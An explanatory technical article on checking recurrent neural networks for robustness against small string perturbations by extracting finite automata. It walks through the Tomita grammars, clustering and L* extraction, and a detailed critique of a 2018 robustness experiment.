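# Verifying the Robustness of Recurrent Neural Networks by Extracting Automata

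## What it means to verify a recurrent network against adversarial samples

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used such networks for speech recognition, handwriting recognition and time-series prediction, and as controllers in physical systems. Transformers have replaced them in most language work, but recurrent networks are still used where data arrive as a stream and computing power is limited. Verifying a network means proving that it has a stated property. Here that property is robustness, which means that a small change to an input should not change the network's answer if the correct label stays the same.

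Robustness is an attractive property to verify partly because people can define it mathematically. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would hardly need the network. Robustness is easier to define because it only compares the network's outputs on neighbouring inputs. One way to study it in recurrent networks is to build a finite automaton, a much simpler machine, that imitates the network, and to analyse the automaton instead. The difficulty is that a proof about the automaton may not hold for the network.

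### Recurrent networks as string classifiers

Consider strings of 0s and 1s. The network needs vectors, so each symbol becomes a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place reserved for that symbol and zeros elsewhere: 0 becomes (1, 0) and 1 becomes (0, 1). The network starts from a fixed hidden state $h_0$ and updates it at each symbol $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

In the simplest architecture, the Elman network, the update is

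$$h_t = \varphi(U x_t + W h_{t-1} + b),$$

where training sets the numbers in the matrices $U$ and $W$ and the vector $b$, and $\varphi$ is a squashing function such as tanh, applied to each component. Other architectures, among them the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), have a more elaborate $f$. A second-order network multiplies each component of the hidden state by each component of the input and gives every such product its own weight.

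After the last symbol, an output function turns the final hidden state into a score, and the network accepts the string if the score passes a threshold. Bollig's example is a spam filter that reads an email word by word. The set of strings that a network accepts is its language. Since the same $f$ applies at every step, the network gives an answer for strings of any length, even strings far longer than any in its training data.

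### Finite automata and the Tomita grammars

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) also reads a string symbol by symbol, but it has only finitely many states. It consists of an alphabet, a set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole string.

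A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it. One example is the language of all strings that do not contain 000. An automaton for it only has to track how many 0s have come in a row. Three accepting states represent none, one and two, and a third consecutive 0 leads to a fourth, rejecting state that the automaton can never leave.

A recurrent network resembles an automaton, and Bollig treats it as one with infinitely many states, one for every possible hidden vector. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) note in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* that what recurrent networks can express depends on the architecture but generally goes beyond the regular languages, which are all that an automaton with finitely many states can recognize.

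Most experiments in this area use seven small regular languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. In the table, a star means "repeated zero or more times", and a run is an unbroken block of one symbol.

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | Accepted | Rejected | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `1*` | 1111 | 1101 | 2 |
| 2 | `(10)*` | 1010 | 1001 | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s has an odd run of 0s anywhere after it | 1001 | 1011 | 5 |
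| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 1001 | 0001 | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 0110 | 0111 | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 0011 | 0001 | 3 |
| 7 | `0*1*0*1*` | 0101 | 1010 | 5 |

The last column gives the number of states in the smallest complete automaton, including any rejecting state that the automaton cannot leave. Published counts differ slightly. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) gives five states for the largest automaton, which agrees with the table, while *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a range of three to six.

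Wang and colleagues describe Grammar 3 as requiring that an odd run of 1s is "always followed" by an even run of 0s. If "followed" means "immediately followed", the string 100110 passes. The regular expression that Weiss and colleagues use rejects that string, because the single 1 at the start has a single 0 somewhere after it. The table follows the regular expression. In an experiment that counts a network's mistakes, this difference could cause a correct answer to be counted as an error.

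These toy languages are useful because the correct automaton for each is known, so a researcher can compare an extracted automaton with it. Film reviews or source code may have no correct automaton. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) still uses networks trained on the Tomita grammars to compare its method with earlier ones.

### Why strings are harder than images

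An adversarial sample is a slightly changed input that the network misclassifies, although the change does not affect its correct label. Checking whether an input meets this definition requires a distance to measure the change and an oracle to decide the changed input's correct label.

For images, the oracle and the distance are both easy to define. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe the usual method in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*. In principle the oracle is a person looking at the picture, but a faint change to the pixels does not change what the picture shows, so researchers give the altered copy the same label as the original. They measure distance with a standard norm, such as the largest change to any single pixel.

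A string does not always keep its label when it is slightly changed. Grammar 5, for example, accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Flipping any one digit of an accepted string makes both counts odd, so the network should change its answer rather than remain stable. Natural language has a similar but less clear-cut problem. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a single word fooled a sentiment classifier, but the altered sentence was ungrammatical, so it is doubtful whether this was a fair test.

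Grammar 4 is an intermediate case. The string 1001 is in the language, and flipping one digit produces four neighbours. Two of them, 0001 and 1000, contain 000, so their correct label has changed. The other two, 1101 and 1011, are still in the language, and only these can be adversarial samples. If the network accepts 0001, that is a different kind of mistake, which a check for adversarial samples around 1001 will not detect.

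Two common measures of the distance between strings are the Hamming distance and the edit distance. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The edit distance is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of single symbols that turns one string into the other, and it also applies to strings of different lengths. The strings 0101 and 1010 differ at every position, so their Hamming distance is 4, but their edit distance is only 2, because deleting the first 0 of 0101 and adding a 0 at the end gives 1010. In their comparative study, Wang and colleagues fix the length of the strings and allow only substitutions, so what they call edit distance is the Hamming distance. A claim that a network tolerates "a distance of 2" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which operations are allowed.

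### The two forms of the verification problem

Write $\lambda(x)$ for the label that the oracle gives to a string $x$, $f(x)$ for the label that the network gives it (the letter now stands for the whole classifier), and $d$ for the distance. Let $x$ be a string that the network classifies correctly. In its yes-or-no form, the verification problem fixes a distance $r$ and asks whether there is a string $x'$ with

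$$d(x, x') \le r, \qquad \lambda(x') = \lambda(x), \qquad f(x') \ne \lambda(x).$$

If there is none, the network is robust at $x$ up to distance $r$.

The other form of the problem is to find the maximal tolerable perturbation, the largest $r$ for which no such $x'$ exists. Distances between strings are whole numbers, so this is one less than the distance from $x$ to its nearest adversarial sample. Suppose a network classifies 1101 and 1011 correctly but rejects 1111, which is in grammar 4 and two flips from 1001. Its maximal tolerable perturbation at 1001 is then 1, in Hamming distance. Wang and colleagues speak of *approximating* this number. A single adversarial sample gives an upper bound, but a lower bound requires showing that no string up to some distance is adversarial.

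Brute force can check a network's robustness around one string if the distance is small. A binary string of length 200 has 200 neighbours at Hamming distance 1, and a computer can run the network on all of them. There are another 19,900 neighbours at distance 2 and another 1,313,400 at distance 3, so checking them all soon becomes impractical, even for just one of the infinitely many possible strings.

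An automaton avoids this problem because standard algorithms can answer questions about all the strings it accepts, of every length, by exploring its finite set of states. For example, they can decide whether two automata disagree on any string and, if so, find a shortest one. No such general algorithm exists for recurrent networks. Bollig proves that even the question of whether a given network accepts any string at all is undecidable.

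### Extracting an automaton by clustering hidden states

Extraction means building an automaton that imitates a trained network. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces extraction by clustering to work by Lee Giles and colleagues in 1991 and 1992.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to construct an automaton from a recurrent network that visits only finitely many hidden states. Each hidden state becomes a state of the automaton, the transitions follow the network's updates, and the network's output at each hidden state determines whether the automaton accepts there. This works because each update depends only on the current hidden state and the next symbol, so if two input prefixes lead to the same hidden state, the network gives the same outputs for both whenever the same symbols follow.

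Trained networks seldom return to exactly the same vector, though they may return close to it. Clustering treats "close" as "the same". In the form that both of the 2018 papers by Wang and colleagues use, it has three steps:

1. Run the network over a set of strings and record the hidden state after every symbol. Sort the recorded vectors into $K$ clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places $K$ centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. The clusters become the states.
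2. For each cluster and each symbol, count which cluster the network moves to next. Keep the frequent transitions and drop the rare ones.
3. Minimise the result, that is, merge any states that no continuation can tell apart.

The counting step can remove adversarial samples from the extracted automaton. Suppose that a cluster contains a hundred recorded vectors, and that on the symbol 0 the network takes 95 of them to cluster B and five to cluster C. The automaton sends all hundred to B. If the five are the ones that go on to a wrong answer, the automaton leaves out the path that leads to it.

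Weiss and colleagues object that the user fixes the number of clusters, $K$, before extraction begins, and that the method cannot detect when a cluster is too coarse. In practice, people run it with several values of $K$ and choose the best automaton by a rule of thumb.

### Extracting an automaton by queries: L*

The other family of methods does not require access to the network's internals. It builds on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown regular language from a teacher. The learner can ask whether a given string is in the language (a membership query) or whether a proposed automaton is correct (an equivalence query). If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton misclassifies.

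The learner keeps a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. Each cell records whether the beginning followed by the ending is in the language. Beginnings whose rows have different entries must lead to different states.

Grammar 2, `(10)*`, illustrates the procedure. At the start, the only ending in the table is the empty one. The empty string is in the language, while 0 and 1 are not, so the table has two kinds of row and the learner proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only the empty string. The teacher returns the counterexample 10, and the learner adds its ending 0 as a column. The new column distinguishes the beginnings 0 and 1, since 00 is outside the language and 10 is in it, so the automaton needs a third state. The remaining membership queries show that 10 behaves like the empty string and 11 behaves like 0, which fills in the transitions,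 and the next proposal is correct.

If the language is regular and the teacher answers correctly, L* always ends with the smallest correct automaton, in a number of steps polynomial in the size of that automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. When the teacher is a trained network, membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. But nobody has an exact and practical way to compare a network with an automaton on all strings, so equivalence queries can't be answered reliably and the guarantee no longer holds. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe a variant, also Angluin's, that tests the proposed automaton on randomly drawn strings. Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a second, coarser one that they build from the hidden states, and they acknowledge that agreement between the two does not guarantee that either matches the network.

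### Oracle or surrogate

An automaton can enter the verification of a network in two quite different capacities, and the literature's vocabulary does little to keep them apart.

An automaton used as an oracle gives the correct labels against which the network is tested. When the grammar is known, as with the seven Tomita grammars, the automaton comes from the grammar and doesn't depend on the network. The main robustness experiment in the 2018 verification study by Wang and colleagues uses an automaton this way. When the automaton is a surrogate, the analyst extracts it from the network, examines it, and then claims that the findings also hold for the network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use the phrase "surrogate model" in this sense. Wang and colleagues, confusingly, use "surrogate oracle" for an extracted automaton that serves as the oracle when the true grammar is unknown.

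That last arrangement has a problem when the automaton is extracted from the same network it is used to check. Suppose the true rule is grammar 4, no 000, but a network has learned to reject only strings that contain 0000. It correctly rejects 00001. Flipping the first digit gives 10001, which still contains 000, so the correct label is still "reject", but the network accepts it. This is an adversarial sample. If the oracle is a perfect copy of the network, it also accepts 10001, so the check treats the correct label as having changed and skips the string. The more closely the automaton matches the network, the more of the network's errors the check misses. Such a comparison can measure how faithfully the automaton copies the network, and Wang and colleagues propose it for that purpose as well.

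### Three grades of assurance

An adversarial sample proves that the network is not robust, no matter how the sample was found, because anyone can run the network on the string and compare its output with the oracle's label. Claims that *no* adversarial samples exist vary greatly in strength.

A sound certificate proves that no adversarial sample exists within a stated distance of a given string. Running the network on all strings within that distance yields such a certificate, provided the oracle is right. When inputs are vectors of real numbers, there are infinitely many neighbours, and a proof has to cover them all at once. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, work towards such proofs by bounding the network's internal values directly, without an automaton. They describe how small errors in the bounds accumulate from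 step to step. Exact methods avoid these errors, but according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025), they work only for small networks.

A statistical guarantee is weaker. It bounds the probability of an error, at a given confidence level, for strings drawn from a fixed distribution. For example, if the network erred on 1% of strings or more, the chance of drawing 299 strings in a row without an error would be at most $0.99^{299}$, which is just under 5%. So if 299 draws produce no errors, we can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

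A statistical guarantee on a network's error rate depends on the distribution from which strings are drawn. Khmelnitsky and colleagues draw strings by adding random symbols and stopping with a fixed probability $p$ before each new one. With two equally likely symbols and $p = 0.1$, any particular string of length 20 turns up about once in 86 million draws. The string and its 20 neighbours at Hamming distance 1 together have a probability of roughly one in four million. A network could misclassify all 21 and still pass with an error rate far below 1%. A guarantee over all strings therefore provides very little information about the neighbourhood of any one string, where adversarial samples lie by definition.

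The weakest evidence is a test that found no errors, reported without a distribution or confidence level. A high score on a test set is often no stronger than this. Weiss and colleagues report that for many networks with 100% accuracy on their training data and on large test sets, their extraction method found many simple strings that the network misclassified.

An analysis of a surrogate does not fit neatly into any of these grades. The proof may be correct for the automaton, but it supports a claim about the network only as strongly as the evidence that the two agree on the strings in question. That evidence is usually an average over a test sample. If they agree on 99.9% of the sample, they differ on one string in a thousand, and the average does not show which strings those are.

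## The 2018 experiment with an automaton as judge of perturbed strings

In 2018 Wang, Zhang, Liu and Giles tried to extend robustness verification from networks that classify images to networks that classify strings. Much of their paper is about extracting automata, but their robustness experiment uses the grammar's own automaton as the oracle. The experiment therefore measures how well five kinds of recurrent network withstand small changes to their input strings, but does not test whether an extracted automaton could serve as the oracle.

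### Two conditions from work on feed-forward networks

Most verification research at the time dealt with feed-forward networks, which take an input of fixed size and carry no hidden state from step to step. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, sorted that research by the property to be proved. One property is invariance, which holds if the output meets a stated condition whenever the input meets another. Invariance is local if the input condition restricts the input to a small region. Another is equivalence, which holds if two networks give the same output on every input, or outputs that differ by less than a set tolerance. Leofante and colleagues found much work on invariance but only one paper on equivalence.

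Wang, Zhang, Liu and Giles adapt both properties to strings. Let $x$ be a string that the network classifies correctly, and let $P(x)$ be the set of perturbed versions that the network ought to treat like $x$. For strings, these are the neighbours whose correct label has not changed:

$$P(x) = \{\, x' : d(x,x') \le r \ \text{ and } \ \lambda(x') = \lambda(x) \,\}.$$

The local condition, their equation 1, requires the network to give every member of this set the same label as $x$:

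$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in P(x).$$

The global condition, their equation 2, compares the network with an automaton $A$ on all strings:

$$f(x) = A(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If $A$ is the correct automaton for the language, the global condition implies the local one everywhere, because a network that is never wrong has no adversarial samples. But the global condition covers infinitely many strings, so the experiment tests the local condition on a sample of strings.

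### Algorithm 1 step by step

The procedure needs a network $f$, an automaton $A$, a string length $N$, a number of samples $T$ and a maximum distance. As printed, it deals with positive strings, meaning those in the language:

1. Draw $T$ strings of length $N$ that both the automaton and the network accept, and set a counter to zero.
2. For each of these strings, list the strings within the maximum distance.
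3. Go through the list. If the automaton rejects a neighbour, skip it, because its correct label has changed.
4. If the automaton accepts a neighbour and the network rejects it, the neighbour is an adversarial sample. Add one to the counter and go on to the next of the $T$ strings.
5. At the end, report the adversarial accuracy $\gamma$, the share of the $T$ strings that had no adversarial sample among their neighbours.

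For negative strings, the labels swap roles.

The last line of the printed algorithm, $\gamma = 1 - \text{count}/N$, mistakenly divides by the length of the strings, $N$, instead of the number of strings, $T$. With 100 strings of length 200, this formula would give at least 0.5 even if every string failed. One of the published scores is 0.0396, so the experiment itself must have divided by $T$.

The search fails a string and stops as soon as it finds one adversarial sample, so $\gamma$ does not measure how many adversarial samples a string has. The first step also discards any string that the network already misclassifies, so a network could misclassify most long strings and still have a high $\gamma$ on the rest.

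### The grammars, the strings and the networks

The researchers ran the test on Tomita grammars 3, 4 and 7, with strings of length 200 and a maximum edit distance of 1. For each network and grammar, they drew 100 positive and 100 negative strings, repeated this 30 times and averaged the scores, so each score is based on 3,000 strings.

The networks had learned from much shorter strings. The data sets in Wang and colleagues' companion comparative study contained strings of at most 12 symbols for grammars 3 and 4 and at most 16 for grammar 7. The robustness test used long strings because all the networks were already accurate on short ones and recurrent networks are known to have trouble keeping track of distant symbols.

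Four of the five architectures are the Elman network, the second-order network, the GRU and the LSTM. The fifth is the multiplicative integration network (MI-RNN), whose update is

$$h_t = \tanh(\alpha \odot U x_t \odot W h_{t-1} + \beta_1 \odot W h_{t-1} + \beta_2 \odot U x_t + b),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component and training also sets the vectors $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The first term multiplies the input by the hidden state, which an Elman network only adds together. A second-order network goes further. With one-hot inputs, its update amounts to choosing a separate matrix for each symbol and applying it to the hidden state, much as an automaton has a separate column of transitions for each symbol.

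The networks had roughly equal numbers of trainable parameters. In the comparative study, the target for these three grammars was about 1,220, which allows a hidden state of 33 numbers in an Elman network or 20 in a second-order one. The 30 repetitions appear to draw new strings for the same trained network, since the researchers mention no retraining at this stage. If so, a difference between two columns of the results may be specific to the two networks tested and may not hold for their architectures in general.

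Wang, Zhang, Liu and Giles left out grammars 1, 2, 5 and 6 because almost every string one edit away from a positive string of these grammars is negative. This leaves hardly any candidates for adversarial samples, which must keep the label of the original string. Under grammars 2, 5 and 6, no single insertion, deletion or substitution turns an accepted string into another accepted string. Under grammar 1, which accepts only strings of 1s, only adding or removing a 1 does so.

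This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, it covers only positive strings. A long random string that grammar 1 or 2 rejects has hundreds of neighbours that the grammar also rejects, so the researchers could have tested negative strings for both. Second, grammar 7 barely qualifies by the same standard. A typical accepted string of length 200 consists of four long runs, of 0s, 1s, 0s and 1s. Changing a digit in the middle of a run splits it and takes the string out of the language. Only the six digits next to the three boundaries between runs can change safely. Lengthening or shortening one of the runs by a symbol adds eight more allowed edits.

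Under grammar 4, far more substitutions leave an accepted string's label unchanged, because turning a 0 into a 1 never creates 000 and turning a 1 into a 0 often doesn't either. If every accepted string of length 200 is equally likely, about 150 of the 200 possible substitutions preserve the label on average.

### The results

The table gives the average adversarial accuracy $\gamma$ for each network.

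| Grammar | Strings | Second-order | Elman | MI-RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | positive | 1.00 | 0.0396 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4 | positive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | positive | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 7 | negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

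The researchers found no adversarial samples for the second-order network and the MI-RNN, the two architectures that multiply input and hidden state. For the other three, a score of 1.00 could still include as many as 15 failures in 3,000 if the scores are rounded to two decimals.

The only very low score was the Elman network's on positive strings of grammar 3, where only about 119 of the 3,000 strings had no adversarial sample one edit away. A faulty definition of grammar 3, whose usual wording is ambiguous, can't explain this result, because the other four networks scored 1.00 against the same oracle. The researchers repeated the test on an Elman network with strings of lengths from 100 to 200. They concluded from the change in score that the network does not generalise to long strings and that this may expose it to attack.

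That conclusion is plausible, but it makes the failure seem less like the adversarial samples known from image recognition, where specially chosen pictures fool a network that does well on ordinary ones. This network may simply be unreliable on strings more than ten times as long as those it was trained on, and checking a string's neighbours gives it many chances to make a mistake. The same network scored 1.00 on negative strings of grammar 3, which would fit a tendency to reject long strings. The experiment doesn't settle whether the network is generally unreliable on long strings, because $\gamma$ leaves out the strings that the network misclassified to begin with.

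Wang, Zhang, Liu and Giles rate grammar 7 as the simplest of the three by average edit distance, which measures how far a grammar's accepted strings are from its rejected ones. Yet three of the five networks had adversarial samples on it. The researchers suggest that the networks overfitted because accepted strings are so rare. Grammar 7 accepts 3,212 of the 131,070 binary strings with 1 to 16 symbols.

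The scores for different grammars are hard to compare directly because the number of tests per string differs. The LSTM scored 0.98 on positive strings of grammar 7. If the test allowed only substitutions, each of these strings had about six relevant neighbours, so a 2% failure rate means the LSTM was wrong on roughly one neighbour in 300. A grammar 4 string has about 150 relevant neighbours, and a network that made independent errors at the same rate would score only about 0.6 there. The gap between 0.98 and 1.00 therefore understates how much worse the LSTM did on grammar 7 than on grammar 4.

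### How a network with the wrong rule could pass

A network that rejects every string would score 1.00 on negative strings, because it would still reject them after any perturbation. The scores for positive and negative strings are therefore informative only when read together, and even then they can miss a serious mistake.

The network in the earlier example, which should have learned to reject 000 but learned to reject only 0000, accepts every string in grammar 4, including every accepted neighbour of an accepted string. Its score on positive strings is therefore exactly 1.00. If negative strings are drawn uniformly from the strings of length 200 that contain 000, they have on average about six separate runs of four or more 0s. The network correctly rejects such a string, and a single edit can break up only one of those runs. The network can fail only if the string has exactly one such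 run, which happens for about six strings in a thousand. Its score on negative strings is therefore above 0.99, although it has learned the wrong rule.

Algorithm 1 skips the strings that would expose this network's errors, which are those where the correct label changes but the network's answer doesn't. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark that contains such strings. It covers 1,800 regular languages, and some of its test sets consist of pairs of strings one edit apart, only one of which is in the language. *MLRegTest* calls these test sets "adversarial", which reverses the usual meaning, since a good network must change its answer between the two strings.

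Suppose we draw such a pair for grammar 4 by choosing an accepted string and a single substitution that makes the grammar reject it. In about two pairs out of three, the changed string's longest run of 0s is exactly three, and the 0000 network wrongly accepts it, so the error that was almost invisible in the 2018 test would be obvious.

Van der Poel and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and transformers on strings of 20 to 29 symbols. The networks generally did worse on the pairs than on randomly drawn strings, and the researchers warn that good results on random test data can give a false impression that a network has learned the correct rule. They note that Weiss and colleagues observed this in 2018, but call the size of the effect in their own results striking.

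The way the strings are drawn also matters, because different sampling methods can test a network on very different strings. Wang, Zhang, Liu and Giles say only that they sampled at random. They cannot have drawn random binary strings and kept those that grammar 4 accepts, because only about 6 in 100 million strings of length 200 would qualify. One has to generate accepted strings from the automaton, and an obvious way is to start in its first state and keep choosing among the permitted transitions with equal probability. For grammar 7, the first three runs would then end after about six symbols on average, and the remaining 190 or so symbols would all be 1s, because another 0 would lead to rejection. If every accepted string were equally likely, the four runs would instead have an average length of about 50.

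Van der Poel and colleagues met the same problem in a language over 64 symbols whose strings must contain the substring aa. When they chose transitions with equal probability, aa nearly always appeared at the end of the string. They therefore weighted the transitions so that every accepted string of a given length had the same chance of being chosen. The percentages and averages for random strings here assume this uniform choice of strings.

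### What zero failures in 3,000 strings supports

For each individual string, the evidence can be very strong. Besides its 200 neighbours by substitution, a binary string of length 200 has neighbours by insertion and deletion. The number of strings that one can reach by inserting $t$ symbols into a string of length $n$ over $q$ symbols is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t} \binom{n+t}{i}(q-1)^i,$$

a result of Levenshtein's for which Pi and Zhang (2025), in *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls*, give a new proof. With $n = 200$, $t = 1$ and $q = 2$, this gives $1 + 201 = 202$ neighbours by insertion, whatever the string. Deletion is different, because the number of results depends on the string's runs, a dependence that *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* (2022) discusses. Deleting any symbol from a given run has the same effect, so there is one neighbour by deletion for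 each run. A string of 200 equal symbols has one, and a string that alternates throughout has 200.

A string has between 403 and 602 neighbours at edit distance 1, or 200 if the test allowed only substitutions, as the comparative study does. In either case, Algorithm 1 as printed checks every neighbour until it finds a failure, so a string that passes has a sound certificate and a maximal tolerable perturbation of at least 1. The labels are correct because the oracle is the grammar's own automaton.

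Wang, Zhang, Liu and Giles nevertheless describe the method as computationally limited because, they say, computing edit distance is NP-hard. They are mistaken, since the standard algorithm takes time proportional to the product of the two strings' lengths, or about 40,000 steps for two strings of length 200. At distance 1 the algorithm is unnecessary, because one can list the neighbours directly. The method is limited by how fast the number of neighbours grows with the distance and by how many strings there are to check.

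We can infer much less from the sample about the strings that nobody checked. If the 3,000 strings are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the earlier calculation for 299 draws also applies here. A score with no failures then supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand strings from that distribution has an adversarial sample at distance 1.

This bound applies to one network, one grammar and one label at a time. The second-order network and the MI-RNN have twelve scores in total. The bound has to rise to about 0.18% to hold for all twelve failure rates at once with 95% confidence.

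A failure rate below 0.1% may be satisfactory for a user whose inputs resemble the sample, but it is little assurance against someone who is looking for a failure. If one string in a thousand had an adversarial neighbour, an attacker who drew strings from the same distribution and ran the same check on each could expect to find one after about a thousand attempts. Grammar 4 accepts about $10^{53}$ strings of length 200, so a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about $10^{50}$ failures at that length.

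A sample of 3,000 strings can't establish that grammar 4 has no adversarial sample at this length. Starting from any accepted string, we can change the 0s into 1s one at a time, and every string along the way is also accepted. Suppose that a network classifies the final string, 200 1s, correctly, but wrongly rejects some accepted string $w$. Then somewhere on the path from $w$ to the string of 1s, the network gets one string wrong and the next one right. The wrong one is an adversarial sample at distance 1 from the right one. So if the network gets the string of 1s right, there are no adversarial samples around accepted strings of length 200 only if it classifies all $10^{53}$ of them correctly.

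Grammar 7 is different, and here the experiment stopped short of a much stronger result. By the formula in the comparative study of Wang and colleagues, the number of accepted strings of length $N$ is

$$\binom{N-1}{3} + 2\binom{N-1}{2} + 2(N-1) + 2,$$

which for $N = 200$ comes to 1,333,501. An adversarial sample within one edit of an accepted string of length 200 must itself be an accepted string, of length 199, 200 or 201. There are about four million of these altogether, few enough to run the network on each one. If it accepted them all, that would prove that no positive string of length 200 has an adversarial sample at distance 1. For this grammar and length, one could replace the statistical claim about positive strings with a proof.

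### When the judge comes from the network it judges

The experiment depends on having the correct automaton, which would need to be extracted only if the grammar were unknown. The printed version of Algorithm 1 lists an "extracted DFA" among its inputs. Wang, Zhang, Liu and Giles argue that the automata they extracted from certain networks are accurate enough to replace the true one, but the reported robustness scores do not test that argument.

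An automaton that copies its network perfectly also copies the network's errors, as the 0000 example showed. If such a copy were the judge, Algorithm 1 would never count a failure, and even the Elman network that scored 0.0396 would score 1.00.

If the automaton is an imperfect copy of the network, the two can disagree, but a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. The table lists how the algorithm would treat different neighbours of an accepted string.

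| Correct label of the neighbour | Network's label | Automaton's label | Algorithm 1 | Is it really an adversarial sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | reject | accept | counts a failure | yes |
| accept | reject | reject | skips it | yes |
| reject | reject | accept | counts a failure | no |

In an example of the last row using Grammar 4, the network is perfect, but a poor extraction produces an automaton that rejects only 0000. Changing the first digit of the accepted string 1001 gives 0001, which contains 000. The network correctly rejects 0001 but the automaton accepts it, so Algorithm 1 counts it as an adversarial sample, although the network has none.

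An extracted automaton would make a good judge if it removed the network's errors and changed nothing else. This is plausible, since extraction by clustering drops rare transitions, and the same 2018 study did recover the correct automaton from some of its networks. But the researchers knew these automata were correct because they could compare them with the true ones. Without the true grammar, a researcher can't tell an automaton that has lost the network's errors from one that has introduced its own, since both disagree with the network on some strings. High fidelity on a test set doesn't help, because it shows only that the disagreements are few.

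When the network and the automaton disagree on a string, researchers can use outside evidence to decide which is right, either from a person who knows the correct label or from a specification that covers the string. The disagreement then only suggests which string to check, and researchers don't have to assume that the automaton is correct.

Wang, Zhang, Liu and Giles propose running the procedure with an extracted automaton, and say the purpose is to examine the fidelity of the extraction. In that use, a score of 1.00 on positive strings means only that the search found no string among the samples and their neighbours that the automaton accepts and the network rejects.

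## How large a perturbation a string tolerates

The 2018 robustness test changed each string by one edit. How much one edit matters depends on the grammar. Flipping any digit of an accepted string of grammar 5 takes it out of the language, but a string of 200 1s stays in grammar 4 after any one or two edits. Wang and colleagues introduced the average edit distance to quantify such differences by measuring how far apart a grammar's accepted and rejected strings are.

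### The average edit distance of a grammar

Let $X_+^N$ and $X_-^N$ be the sets of accepted and rejected strings of length $N$, and let $d(x, S)$ be the distance from a string $x$ to the nearest member of a set $S$. Definition 1 of the verification study is then

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\lim_{N\to\infty}\left(\frac{1}{|X_+^N|}\sum_{x\in X_+^N} d(x, X_-^N) + \frac{1}{|X_-^N|}\sum_{x\in X_-^N} d(x, X_+^N)\right).$$

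This is the mean of two averages, one over the accepted strings and one over the rejected strings, so the two classes have equal weight even if one contains a single string and the other contains millions. The table gives its values at four lengths, before taking the limit.

| Grammar | $N = 8$ | $N = 10$ | $N = 12$ | $N = 14$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.51 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
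| 3 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 1.75 |

Wang and colleagues sort the grammars into three classes by the limit, which is infinite for grammars 1, 2 and 7, greater than 1 for grammars 3 and 4, and exactly 1 for grammars 5 and 6. They regard a grammar with a small limit as more complex, because strings with opposite labels lie close together and a network must be sensitive to small changes.

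Grammar 1 at length 8 is easy to work out by hand. The only accepted string is 11111111, and one edit takes it out of the language. To turn one of the 255 rejected strings into 11111111, we have to change each of its 0s. The 256 strings of length 8 contain 1,024 0s between them, so the rejected strings need 1,024/255 edits on average, or about 4.02. The mean of 1 and 4.02 is 2.51. For any length, the value is

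$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{N}{2}\cdot\frac{2^N}{2^N-1}\right),$$

which grows by about a quarter with each added symbol.

The growth in average edit distance comes entirely from the rejected strings. At length 200 the average for grammar 1 is 50.5, yet one edit still takes the accepted string out of the language. A large average therefore doesn't mean that accepted strings can withstand large changes.

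The table counts only substitutions, as the comparative study does throughout. The verification study's definition of edit distance also allows insertions and deletions, but it reports the same numbers. The two definitions agree for grammar 1, where each 0 takes one edit to fix under either, but they differ for grammar 2. The only string of length 8 that grammar 2 accepts is 10101010. Turning 01010101 into that string takes eight substitutions, but only two edits if insertions and deletions are allowed, deleting the first 0 and adding a 0 at the end. Correcting the distance for this one string would lower the table's entry for grammar 2 from 2.51 to 2.50, and correcting it for other strings would lower the entry further.

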